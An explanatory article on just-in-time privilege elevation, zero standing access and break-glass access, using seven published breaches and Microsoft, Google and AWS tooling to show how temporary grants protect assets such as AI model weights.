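# Just-in-time privilege elevation, zero standing access and break-glass procedures

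## What privileged access is and why permanent access is a risk

Privileged access is the ability to change, read or copy what ordinary users of a computer system cannot, such as production servers (the machines that do an organization's live work), security settings, or the files that make up an AI model. Organizations used to give administrators this access permanently. Many now grant it on request, for a stated purpose and a limited time, and their software removes it automatically. This is called just-in-time elevation. Applied fully, it leads to zero standing privilege, which Microsoft calls zero standing access, where no account holds privileged access until someone grants a specific request. Any such scheme also needs an emergency route for when the normal one fails, known as break-glass access after the fire alarms kept behind glass.

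*Privileged user*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term as someone "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security functions that ordinary users are not allowed to perform. A computer can check that somebody authorized a person, but not that the person deserves the trust. The Australian government's *Privileged user accounts* covers accounts that can modify system configurations, the privileges of other accounts, security settings and event logs, as well as users with limited rights who can still bypass some of a system's controls. A person who can edit the event log can remove the record of their own actions. AI developers need a slightly broader definition that includes read-only access, because someone can copy a model without changing anything on the machine.

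### One repair under two arrangements

Suppose an AI developer runs a chatbot on several hundred servers, and one of them stops answering at two in the morning. The server holds a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The engineer on call has to log in, read the logs, restart a program and perhaps change a setting. Her ordinary account allows none of this, so she needs an administrator account, which can do much more, including opening the file of weights and sending it elsewhere. The repair doesn't require that power, but the permissions are usually granted together. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes the same problem on an ordinary web server. An automated tool whose only task is to deliver a configuration file often logs in through a general-purpose remote connection, which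 also lets it shut the server down permanently, start a different program in its place and read any data the account can reach.

Under the older arrangement, the engineer's account always has administrator rights, whether or not she is using them. This is called standing privilege. Its advantage is that she can start the repair immediately without waking anyone else.

Under the newer arrangement, her account has no power over the server, only eligibility, which is the lasting right to request a grant. She files a request that names the server, gives the fault report number as her reason, and asks for two hours. A colleague reads and approves it, because the developer requires multi-party approval, under which at least one person besides the requester must consent to a privileged action. (This is also called two-party control, dual authorization or the two-person rule.) The software then issues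 a temporary grant, a record with a holder, a scope, a reason, an approver and an expiry, and withdraws the rights after two hours. If the approval system has broken down, she uses break-glass access, which works without the normal approval and which other people review afterwards. To manage all this, many organizations buy privileged access management (PAM) software, which stores privileged credentials, brokers their use and records the sessions.

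Although the case is invented, companies do use this arrangement. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service named AccessManager. Employees need multi-party approval to access research storage that contains model weights, and grants for such sensitive resources expire. Google Cloud offers its customers a similar tool, with a setting that lets chosen emergency responders proceed without waiting for approval, though the customer can still require a written justification.

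Microsoft distinguishes a permanent administrator, whose role is always active, from an eligible one, who must activate the role before using it. According to Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, both get the same powers, and the only difference is that some people do not need the access all the time. During her two hours, the engineer can do everything a permanent administrator in the same role can, including reading the weights if the role allows it. Reducing what the role allows is separate work, and an organization can adopt time limits without doing any of it.

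### Credentials and session tokens

The server must authenticate and authorize a person before it carries out their request. Barrett and colleagues define authentication as verifying the identity of a user or process, and authorization as evaluating whether to permit a request from a party whose identity is already established. A credential is whatever the person presents for authentication, such as a password, a key file, or a code from a phone. Just-in-time elevation works almost entirely through authorization. The engineer can authenticate at any time, but most of the time she is not authorized to enter the server.

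After a user logs in, the system gives the user's browser or program a session token, a piece of data that proves the login took place, so that the user does not have to enter a password at every click. Anyone who holds the token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. A thief who copies one from the engineer's laptop needs neither her password nor the code on her phone, because she has already supplied both.

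In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that the field still draws on, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended checking every access to every object for authority. They advised designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, which is what a session token does. Galluzzo and Regenscheid address the same problem half a century later in a NIST draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*, the draft warns that weak protection, validation and revocation of tokens still pose a serious risk to US federal systems and cloud services. Letting a temporary grant expire protects little if a token issued under it still works.

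### Three dangers of permanent access

Credential theft is the most direct reason to move away from standing privilege. An administrator's account with permanent rights keeps them even when its owner isn't working, so a thief with her password or token can choose when to use them, as real intruders have done. Twenty engineers with permanent rights have 20 × 168 = 3,360 account-hours of privileged access each week. If each engineer needs only two hours a week, temporary grants cut the total to 40, or about 1.2 percent.

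That figure makes the arrangement look safer than it is, because it assumes that the thief can only wait for a grant to open. A thief who controls the engineer's account can also request one. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a version of this problem when they ask whether there is "any way that O'Hara could access file X". Answering that means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the rule on who has access, and whether he can change the rule on who changes that rule. An eligible account is one step away from access, so its safety depends on how hard that step is for a thief. In Microsoft's system, the organization can require a fresh multifactor check (a second proof of identity besides the password), a written justification, approval by another person, or some combination. If it requires only a justification, the thief can get access by writing one.

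Just-in-time elevation is even harder to apply to accounts that belong to programs. Microsoft does not let customers make an application eligible for a role, because an application cannot carry out the activation steps. The application must instead hold its rights continuously, at best between a start and an end date. Google Cloud lets such accounts raise their own privileges when an automated task requires it. This shortens the exposure, but an intruder who has taken over the program could presumably raise its privileges too.

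Someone with privileged access may also intend harm. Barrett and colleagues ask readers to imagine wanting to do something evil to their own employer, and to consider what they could do, whether anyone would detect it and whether they could cover their tracks. The answers tend to be uncomfortable when the person has standing privilege, because they can act whenever they choose, without anyone's consent and without giving a reason. This is a current concern at AI developers. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report researchers' calls for tighter controls on employee access after an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI.

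Just-in-time elevation protects less against an authorized insider, meaning a person whose job entitles them to hold or request the access they misuse, than against a thief. The insider can wait for a real fault, file a truthful request, and copy a file during the two hours allowed for the repair. The arrangement does give somebody else a chance to ask why the access is needed, and it records the request. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has a forgotten word for this, "prescript", meaning a rule that people must follow before they get access, which makes room for human judgment about the need, so that abuse "is discouraged". That is a fair description of the effect, which falls well short of prevention when the reason given is a good one.

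Permanent access is a risk even without a thief or a malicious insider, because people make mistakes. Barrett and colleagues ask how many of the commands that engineers type by hand during an outage are one typo away from making it worse. They give the same reason for system administrators' old habit of borrowing full powers for one command instead of working all day in an all-powerful account. An accidental deletion can then affect only what the account is allowed to change. Temporary grants extend this habit to whole systems. A command typed into the wrong machine fails outside the grant's window, but still does full damage inside it. Reducing that remaining risk takes a narrower grant or a safe proxy, which is a service that carries out approved operations for people who have no direct access. Google has moved toward safe proxies for its own production systems. Approvers can also judge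 a narrow operation more easily, because they know what "restart this program on this server" will do but not what someone will do with two hours of administrator rights.

### Least privilege and separation of privilege

Most of this arrangement follows from two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. Under least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder argued mainly that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They wrote about the size of the set and did not mention time, but the principle extends naturally to time, because an administrator who has finished repairing a server no longer needs privileges for that job. Least privilege is therefore the reason to limit both the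 duration and the scope of a grant, although the time limit is far easier to implement. Zero standing privilege also comes partly from fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should start from no access and require an argument for each exception.

The principle of separation of privilege is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. Multi-party approval comes directly from this principle. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out its relevance to computers in 1973, and they cite bank safe-deposit boxes and the two commands needed to fire a nuclear weapon as examples. They argue that when different people hold the keys, one "accident, deception, or breach of trust" is no longer enough to expose what the mechanism protects. These correspond fairly well to the three dangers of an engineer making a mistake, a thief impersonating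 her, and the engineer herself acting dishonestly. The protection works only if different people or organizations are responsible for each key, and a colleague who approves every request in effect gives the requester both keys.

Break-glass access suspends both principles, because locking out the people who need to make a repair can be worse than letting them work unsupervised. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably not have objected to the idea, since they offered their rules as warnings and thought that a violation called for careful review of the design.

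### Why model weights are an unusual asset

An organization can restore most of what an administrator can damage. It can rebuild a wrecked server from a backup and replace a stolen password within minutes. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a strategy that relies on this, which they call compromise recording. For some secrets, it is enough to know reliably that a loss has occurred. If an army learns that the enemy has its tactical plan, it can draw up another, which makes the stolen one worthless.

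A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights by training a new model, because the weights are a file and a copy works as well as the original. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the public release of weights as irreversible, because hosting sites can take a model down but motivated people will have kept copies. It says stolen weights are likely to pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations. A thief could remove the safeguards and would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that a developer does. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that people who have downloaded weights can modify, host and redistribute the model without the original developer being able to see or influence what they do.

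Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The weights also have to be kept in many places. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, points out that a model in service is spread across rented hardware and shared data centres and stays unchanged through millions of requests. Somebody must be able to repair each of those machines.

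The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The year before, RAND had written that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone who had legitimately received the file does not count as theft. That distinction matters little for access rights, because an authorized insider could cause the same kind of leak.

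Some features of weights help the defender. They are large, on the order of terabytes for the leading models RAND considered, which makes copying easier to notice or block. They can also stay on a few kinds of secured server, whereas RAND observed in a later report that the research ideas behind a model leak through conversations and visible screens. And most people who use weights never need to read the whole file, so a developer can let them work through an interface that resists copying. But size alone is weak protection against someone who has been granted access. One terabyte takes about thirteen minutes to cross a ten-gigabit-per-second link and a little over two hours at one gigabit, so the engineer's repair window could be long enough to copy the weights.

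Irreversibility therefore changes the value of each control. A review the next morning can catch a bad configuration change in time to reverse it, but if someone has copied the weights, the review can only confirm the theft. The questions for any control are which of the three dangers it reduces and whether it acts before the copy exists. Barrett and colleagues partly answer these for multi-party approval, which they say guards against an insider acting alone and against the compromise of a single workstation. It does not guard against two insiders acting together.

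## Breaches that used permanent administrator access

Investigators, regulators, companies and reporters have described seven breaches between 2020 and 2026 in enough detail to test the argument for temporary grants. In all seven, an outsider found access that was already active, though it did not always belong to a person. At Twitter, Uber and Stryker, the intruder took over the accounts of people with administrator rights. At LastPass, at Okta and at Microsoft in 2024, the intruder used a machine credential, meaning a password, key or permission that one program uses to reach another. At Microsoft in 2023, the intruder used a signing key, the secret a login system uses to mark its session tokens as genuine.

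Just-in-time elevation normally covers only access rights held by people, because it is hard to apply to programs and someone with a signing key can bypass the login system. The verdicts below are untestable judgments. They assume that staff had to request their rights for a few hours at a time and that nothing else about the organization was different.

| Breach | What the intruder used | Kind of credential | Likely effect of temporary grants for staff |
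|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Employees' logins to an internal tool | Human administrator rights | Slight delay |
| Uber, 2022 | Employees' accounts, possibly also a password in a script | Human administrator rights, possibly also a machine credential | Delay, unless the script supplied the rights |
| Stryker, 2026 | An administrator's account | Human administrator rights | Prevention if another person had to approve, otherwise little |
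| LastPass, 2022 | Backup keys in an engineer's password vault | Machine credentials held by a person | Delay, or prevention if staff never saw the keys |
| Okta, 2023 | A support system's service account | Machine credential | None at Okta, possible delay at its customers |
| Microsoft, 2024 | An old test application | Machine credential | Probably none |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A stolen signing key | Signing key | None after the theft, unknown before it |

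### Administrator rights held by people

More than a thousand Twitter employees and contractors could use the internal tool behind the account takeovers of July 2020, according to two former employees cited in *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020). Twitter declined to comment on the figure. The tool could change a user's account settings and give someone else control of the account. According to Twitter, the intruders "manipulated a small number of employees and used their credentials" to take over 45 accounts. They tweeted from accounts including those of Joe Biden, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, and could have read the private messages of 36 accounts.

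Time limits reduce exposure much more for an engineer who needs a server for two hours a week than for a support worker who uses a tool all day. If 1,000 people each held a grant throughout a forty-hour working week, they would have access for a total of 40,000 account-hours instead of 168,000, or 24 percent of the original exposure, compared with 1.2 percent for the engineers in the earlier example. Even this reduction would have helped little, because intruders who trick employees are likely to reach them at work, when their grants are active.

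Narrower grants would have done more, because if each one had covered only the user account named in a support ticket, the intruders would have needed a plausible ticket for every target. Edward Amoroso, a former security chief at AT&T, told Menn and colleagues that the most sensitive account changes should need more than one person's agreement, and the former Twitter security engineer John Adams proposed such a rule for accounts with over 10,000 followers. The intruders hijacked Biden's account but not Donald Trump's. The reporters suggested a possible explanation, which was that Twitter had sharply cut the number of people who could reach national leaders' accounts after a rogue employee briefly deleted Trump's. One account is weak evidence, but it favours having fewer eligible people over having shorter grants.

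In September 2022, an intruder broke into Uber using a contractor's password. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the intruder had probably bought the password from criminals after malware infected the contractor's own device. Each login attempt sent the contractor a second-factor approval request, and after repeated attempts the contractor accepted one. The intruder then got into several other employees' accounts, which gave elevated permissions in tools such as the messaging service Slack and Google's office software. The stolen data included internal messages and information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber found no sign that the intruder had reached the systems that run its apps or its databases of sensitive user information.

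Whether temporary grants would have helped depends on how the intruder got from a contractor's login to those elevated permissions. Uber mentioned only the other employees' accounts. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) instead attributes the access to administrator credentials written into automation scripts on a shared network drive. Both explanations may be true. If employees' accounts held the rights permanently, temporary grants would have left the intruder with accounts that could only request those rights. A password in a script would still have worked, because the script has to run unattended. Even with temporary grants, if activating a role requires only another tap on a phone, an intruder can wear down the phone's owner in the same way as before.

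On 11 March 2026, an intruder attacked Stryker, a US maker of medical equipment. According to Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, the intruder compromised an administrator account and created a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Microsoft's cloud directory. The intruder then used Microsoft Intune, software for managing an organization's computers and phones, to erase nearly 80,000 devices between 5 and 8 a.m. UTC. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm an attack on the company's Microsoft environment. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and some patients' procedures had to be rescheduled because personalized implants arrived late.

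The published account of the method comes from a single unnamed source, whom the news site BleepingComputer quoted first, but the official response is consistent with it. A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organizations to require a second administrative account's approval for actions such as wiping devices. It also pointed them to guidance on Privileged Identity Management, Microsoft's software for just-in-time elevation.

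A time limit on administrator access would hardly have mattered at Stryker. At the reported rate of about 440 devices a minute, a two-hour grant is long enough to erase some 53,000. The new Global Administrator account would also have kept its access after the grant expired, because the role lets its holder create permanent administrators. An approval requirement would have been the real obstacle, since a colleague might well have refused an unexplained request for such powers.

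CISA recommended approval by a second *account*, which is weaker than approval by a second person. The intruder reportedly controlled two administrative accounts by the time the wiping began. If a Global Administrator could add the new account to the list of approvers, the intruder could have requested the wipe from one account and approved it from the other.

### Passwords and keys used by programs

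Okta sells login services to other companies, so a breach there can spread to its customers. A service account (an account that belongs to a program) in its customer support system had permission to view and update support cases. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced the breach to an employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop. The service account's username and password were saved in the employee's personal Google account. Bradbury thought someone had most likely compromised the Google account or the employee's personal device.

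Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the intruder gained access to files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic, which support staff use to diagnose faults and which can contain live session tokens. The intruder used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that Okta later disclosed that the breach had affected all users of the support system.

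Temporary grants for Okta's staff would not have helped, because the password belonged to a program and worked at any hour. It is less clear whether they would have helped at the five customers, where the tokens came from people's sessions. One of Okta's remedies was to make administrators log in again when their network changes, which suggests that Okta was mainly worried about administrators' tokens. If those administrators had only been eligible for their roles, without holding them permanently, a fresh second-factor check at activation could have stopped the thief. But six percent of Okta's customers, more than 1,000 companies, did not protect their administrator accounts with multifactor authentication, according to Okta figures reported by Krebs on Security.

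In January 2024 Microsoft discovered that hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into its corporate email. According to Microsoft, the hackers guessed the password of an account in an old test environment that didn't require a second factor. From there they took over an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then created more applications and used the old one to give them a role that allows access to mailboxes. The hackers also reached source code and internal systems, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry into an earlier breach at the company.

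Just-in-time elevation might have made the test account less useful, but a company that left the account without a second factor was unlikely to have put it under a stricter scheme. The application's rights were the larger problem. Microsoft's system does not let an application be eligible for a role, so the only time limit that could have helped was an end date on its rights, which would have removed them even if everyone had forgotten the application. Without an end date, somebody has to find and remove such rights. Microsoft now advises customers to audit the privileges of every user and application, especially those no longer in use.

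LastPass, which sells a password manager, stored backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud, and employees kept copies of the keys to the backup system. Reading the backups required an access key and an encryption key, according to *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. LastPass kept the encryption key in its source code store in encrypted form. Only four senior employees had the key that decrypted it, each in a work password vault.

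In August 2022 an intruder took over a LastPass software developer's laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, including an encrypted key to the company's backups. On 12 August an intruder, possibly the same one, used a known flaw in media-streaming software to break into the home computer of an engineer, one of four senior employees who could decrypt the key. A keystroke logger captured the engineer's master password, which opened both the personal and the work vault because the engineer had linked them. The intruder used a stolen trusted-device cookie to get past the second-factor check. Between 19 August and 22 September the intruder copied the backups, which held personal data on 1,631,410 UK customers, including names, addresses and phone numbers. The passwords in customers' vaults stayed encrypted, because LastPass never holds the master passwords that open them. The UK Information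 Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £1,228,283.

Only four people at LastPass held the access keys, which is about as few as a company can manage with, but the intruder needed to compromise only one of them. LastPass replaced the keys between 16 and 18 August in response to the laptop intrusion, but the intruder was in the engineer's vault again on 19 August, the day the copying began. The new keys were presumably stored in that vault, which the intruder could already open, so replacing the old ones would have done little to keep the intruder out.

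If engineers had needed to request the decryption key each time, the intruder would have had to file a request or wait for a genuine one. However, while software can shut an engineer out of a server when the two hours are up, it cannot take back a key that a keystroke recorder or a stolen file has already revealed. Access to the key ends only if the organization changes the key after each use. A safe proxy avoids the problem because it decrypts the backup for the engineer without displaying the key. Under such an arrangement, the intruder could not have spent five weeks copying backups after opening one vault.

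### A signing key

The earlier Microsoft breach, in May and June 2023, involved a signing key rather than an administrator's account or a program's password. Servers accept a session token if its signature is valid, so anyone with the key can create one in any user's name. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the Cyber Safety Review Board linked to the Chinese government, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts.

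Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a major outage that it linked to the manual process. Staff got no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. A separate flaw in how the mail servers checked signatures made the consumer key work on business and government accounts too. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

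Zero standing privilege for every administrator at the State Department would not have kept the intruders out of its mail. Their forged tokens passed as those of valid users, who can always read their own mailboxes, so the intruders did not need administrator access. A signing key that also worked for administrators would be worse, because its holder could request a grant as one employee and approve it as another, unless approval required something more than a token.

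Granting access only temporarily might have prevented the theft of the key, but nobody knows how the theft happened. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider taking the key when it was created to an adversary using a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in the memory dump of a crashed machine, but it then found no evidence for this. The group's only other known intrusion into Microsoft's network was in 2021. An engineer had joined through an acquisition with a device that the group had already compromised, and the group captured and reused the engineer's session token. Microsoft believes that this gave the group sensitive identity data and that the two intrusions were probably connected, but the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Microsoft had produced no specific evidence of a connection. If the 2021 intrusion did lead to the theft, tighter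 limits on who could reach the key, and for how long, might have kept it safe. Replacing the key regularly would have helped however it was stolen, as long as servers stopped accepting the old one.

### How far the cases generalize

Three of the seven breaches depended mainly on people's administrator rights, but that fraction can't be generalized to all breaches. The seven are cases that somebody noticed and wrote about, and some attacks are much easier to notice than others. The three that depended on administrator rights were bound to come out, because the Twitter intruders tweeted from some of the most famous accounts in the world, Uber's posted a message to the whole company, and Stryker's erased tens of thousands of machines.

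Intruders who only copied data were harder to find. The State Department detected the 2023 breach because it had paid for a premium licence that included a log of mailbox access, and had written its own alert using that log. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims, and it began looking after the department called. Microsoft's logs typically went back 30 days, so the intrusion may have started earlier than the published date. Okta learned of its breach from customers. The published record therefore probably understates how often intruders copy data unnoticed, which is how a thief would take model weights.

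The seven cases also aren't enough to estimate how much temporary grants reduce the risk. That would require knowing how many organizations kept permanent access and came to no harm, and how many intruders gave up when they found an account that was eligible for privileges but held none. Victims have reasons to disclose a breach, such as legal requirements or customer demands, but they rarely report failed attempts. The cases do show that each of these routes works against large companies, including companies that sell security.

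Some descriptions of these breaches deserve more trust than others. The ICO had legal powers to demand information from LastPass, and the Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed 20 organizations. Microsoft took six months to correct its mistaken explanation of the 2023 theft, and did so only after the Board had asked repeatedly. Okta, Uber and Stryker described their own breaches, and the Twitter figure comes from former employees.

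Delay is the most common verdict in the table, but its value depends on whether anyone notices the intruder in the meantime. Okta was already investigating but missed the downloads for 14 days because, as Bradbury explains, opening a file from a different tab produced a different kind of log entry. At LastPass, an alert about the intruder's activity on 15 October 2022 took 18 days to reach the security team because of confusion over who was responsible for it. The copying had ended almost six weeks before the alert reached them.

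## How a temporary grant is requested, issued and revoked

A two-hour grant may not give exactly two hours of access, although the verdicts on those breaches were based on that assumption. Software has to add the engineer's rights, pass the change on to every system that enforces it and later take the rights away, and each step can be slow or fail. Microsoft, Google and Amazon document the tools they offer cloud customers for this. Microsoft's is Privileged Identity Management, part of its login and directory service, Entra. Google Cloud's is Privileged Access Manager. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a feature for logging in to servers and a sample application called TEAM for wider access, and it also refers customers to products from companies such as CyberArk and Okta.

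### Eligibility and the request

An administrator must make people eligible before they can request a grant. In Google Cloud, the administrator writes an entitlement, a lasting rule that sets who may request a grant, which roles they get and the maximum duration. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, the entitlement also sets whether requesters must give a reason and whether anyone must approve the request. Microsoft lets an organization make eligibility permanent or give it an end date. An end date is useful because eligibility has no visible effect from day to day, so an engineer who changes teams can easily stay eligible for servers she no longer looks after.

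The people who write these rules are a weak point. In Entra, an organization can make activation depend on conditions such as a company-managed device. Anyone who manages its access policies can change or remove those conditions, so Microsoft advises treating such people as highly privileged. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same question of who can change the rules on access. A company that moves its engineers to temporary grants but leaves the scheme's administrators with permanent rights still has standing privilege in a few very powerful accounts.

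When the server in the first example fails at two in the morning, the engineer files her request. A sample request in Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* records the requester, a one-hour duration, the role, the resources it covers, the reason ("Emergency service for outage") and an approval deadline 24 hours later. For planned work, she could schedule the grant up to seven days ahead. Customers on the higher tiers of Google's security service can also let requesters narrow a grant to particular roles and resources, so she could request access to one server instead of the whole project.

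The software checks that the requester is eligible, that the duration is within the limit and that the requester has entered a reason if the rule requires one. It can't verify that the reason is true. Microsoft's tool, for example, can require a support ticket number but doesn't check it against any ticketing system, so it accepts invented numbers.

Microsoft's identity check can also be weaker than it looks. Even if an organization requires multifactor authentication for activation, Entra may not prompt a user who already supplied a second factor earlier in the session, which could help someone who has stolen a session token. To force a new login each time, the organization has to create a separate access policy with its sign-in frequency set to "every time". Even then, one login covers any other role the user activates in the next ten minutes. Many organizations don't set this up, and Compass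 Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) lists weak configuration of Privileged Identity Management among the problems its assessors often see.

### Approval and activation

The request now waits for an approver, unless the organization does not require one. Mistakes in the settings can make approval impossible. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* warns that requests will get stuck if a rule requires more approvals than the approving group has members. In Entra, the default approvers are the administrators whose top-level roles are currently active. If all top-level administrators are only eligible for their roles, activation requires approval and nobody has named specific approvers, the organization is locked out of its own directory. Microsoft recommends naming at least two approvers and keeping emergency accounts.

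Once a colleague has approved the request, Google's software adds a role binding to the access policy. The binding links the engineer to a role, and a condition limits how long it lasts. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, such a change usually takes effect in two minutes but can take seven or longer. Microsoft's tool assigns the role within seconds, although Microsoft says an application that has stored the engineer's old status may not immediately recognize the new one. Terraform, a program many companies use to set up cloud systems from configuration files, can in some modes overwrite Google's temporary role bindings because they are not in its files.

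The organization needs a record of both the grant and what the engineer does while it is active. Google deletes the grant from Privileged Access Manager 30 days after it ends, but keeps the log entries in a separate service. The AWS feature for servers retains requests for a year. TEAM logs what people do during their grants, but according to AWS's *Security and resiliency considerations*, this log includes "management events" and no "data events" by default. Changing the settings of a storage area is a management event, and reading a file from it is a data event. If someone used a grant to download model weights from storage, TEAM's default log would show that they held the grant but not that they downloaded the weights.

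### How a grant ends

An auditor can misread Google's names for a grant's final states. A grant that runs its full time has "ended", while "expired" means that nobody approved the request before the deadline, so the requester never had access. An engineer who finishes a repair twenty minutes into a two-hour grant can give up the remaining time, and Google suggests that organizations recommend this to their staff. According to AWS, either the requester or an approver can revoke access in TEAM, and the software then deletes the temporary assignment.

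Removal can also fail, and a temporary grant can then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Microsoft's *Activate your group membership or ownership in Privileged Identity Management* describes a case in which a group has one permanent owner and a second person activates temporary ownership. The permanent owner then leaves the company. Entra does not allow a group to lose its last owner, so it does not remove the second person when the time is up. It retries for up to 30 days and then stops, and the second person remains an active owner.

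The permitted durations vary widely. The table draws on the three companies' documentation, including AWS's *Create manual approval policies for just-in-time node access* and *Create an auto-approval policy for just-in-time node access*. The figures for Entra groups come from AWS's instructions for using Microsoft's tool to control access to AWS accounts.

| Tool | Range for the maximum duration | Default |
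|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra, directory roles | 1 to 24 hours | Not stated |
| Microsoft Entra, membership of a group | 30 minutes to 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | 30 minutes to 7 days | The organization chooses |
| AWS server access, approved by a person | 1 hour to 14 days | The organization chooses |
| AWS server access, approved automatically | 1 hour only | 1 hour |

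A fourteen-day grant is temporary only in a formal sense. Someone who renews it 26 times a year has access all year round.

### Three ways to issue access

Microsoft's and Google's tools, and TEAM, activate rights on the engineer's existing account. This method is the easiest to adopt, and the logs record her actions under her usual name. Its weakness is that the rights attach to the account rather than the task, so once the role is active, anything that can act as the engineer can use it, including a browser session she opened hours earlier and forgot.

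Another method leaves the engineer's own account unchanged and issues a short-lived credential, such as a token or a signed certificate. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (Avirneni, 2025) describes this for the automated programs that build and release software. The program proves its identity to a broker, which checks the request against a policy and any recorded approvals, then issues a credential that is valid for minutes. This suits programs, which cannot activate a role in Microsoft's system. It also avoids the problem of failed removal, because the credential expires automatically. However, cancelling it early is harder, and Avirneni lists revocation as an open question. The broker also becomes a single point of failure.

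The method only works if someone controls when the broker issues credentials. Google lets users act through a service account by creating short-lived credentials for it. But Google Cloud points out that a user with a permanent right to create these credentials can elevate their own access at any time, which makes the access effectively permanent even though each credential is temporary. This still gives some protection against accidents, because the user has to take a deliberate step before touching anything sensitive.

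*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) takes the idea further in a design for AI agents that change cloud systems. The agent submits a certificate that authorizes one operation and never receives a credential. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate has not been revoked or already used, and that the target system has not changed in the meantime. If these checks pass, the broker creates a credential and carries out the operation itself. It refuses the request if it cannot reach the service that lists revocations. The broker is a safe proxy that uses a short-lived credential, and the design depends on the cloud system rejecting changes from everyone else.

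An organization can also create a new administrator account for each grant and delete it afterwards, so that no privileged account exists between grants for an attacker to steal. But if the deletion fails, an administrator account remains with no one managing it, and anything the engineer left running may continue after the account is deleted. Investigators also have to match each short-lived account to a person. At Stryker, the new Global Administrator was a sign of the attack. That sign would be much harder to spot in a company whose software creates administrator accounts throughout the day.

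A broker that performs the operation looks like the strongest choice for model weights, because the engineer never holds anything that could copy the file. Activating a role is probably the only practical choice for repairs where nobody can list the operations in advance.

### The revocation gap

When a grant ends, the engineer cannot start new sessions, but those she has already started may continue. For example, according to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, a user who opens an AWS account gets a session with its own time limit of up to 12 hours. If an administrator deletes the user, she cannot log in again and loses access to other applications within about 30 minutes, but her open AWS account sessions continue until they reach their time limit.

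In an example from AWS's instructions for using Microsoft's tool, a one-hour grant with a one-hour session limit can give a user three hours of access. The grant lasts an hour, the systems may take up to another hour to withdraw access, and a session opened just before then lasts one more hour. AWS corrected its published figures for these windows in June 2025, which suggests that they are easy to miscalculate. AWS says the default session is one hour, but with the maximum of 12 hours, the same grant could give 14 hours of access.

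An open connection to a server can outlast the grant that allowed it. AWS's *Just-in-time node access using Systems Manager* (2026) states that the software does not automatically end sessions when the approved window closes. Customers have to set a maximum session length and an idle timeout. Otherwise, an engineer with a two-hour window could start copying a file in the last minute and let the transfer finish after access expires.

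Access changes made through Google's Privileged Access Manager usually take effect within minutes, because it changes the access policy. They can take hours in organizations that instead grant access by adding people to a group and removing them later. According to Google Cloud, removing someone from a group generally takes longer to have an effect than adding them, although for security removal should be faster.

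An administrator who suspects that someone has stolen a user's access can't wait for the session to expire. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* describes a rule that denies a particular user all access, even in sessions that are already open. The organization must prepare the rule beforehand and keep the user in it for at least 12 hours, because an old session would otherwise start working again. An administrator who disables the user before ending the user's login session must enable the user again to end that session from the console.

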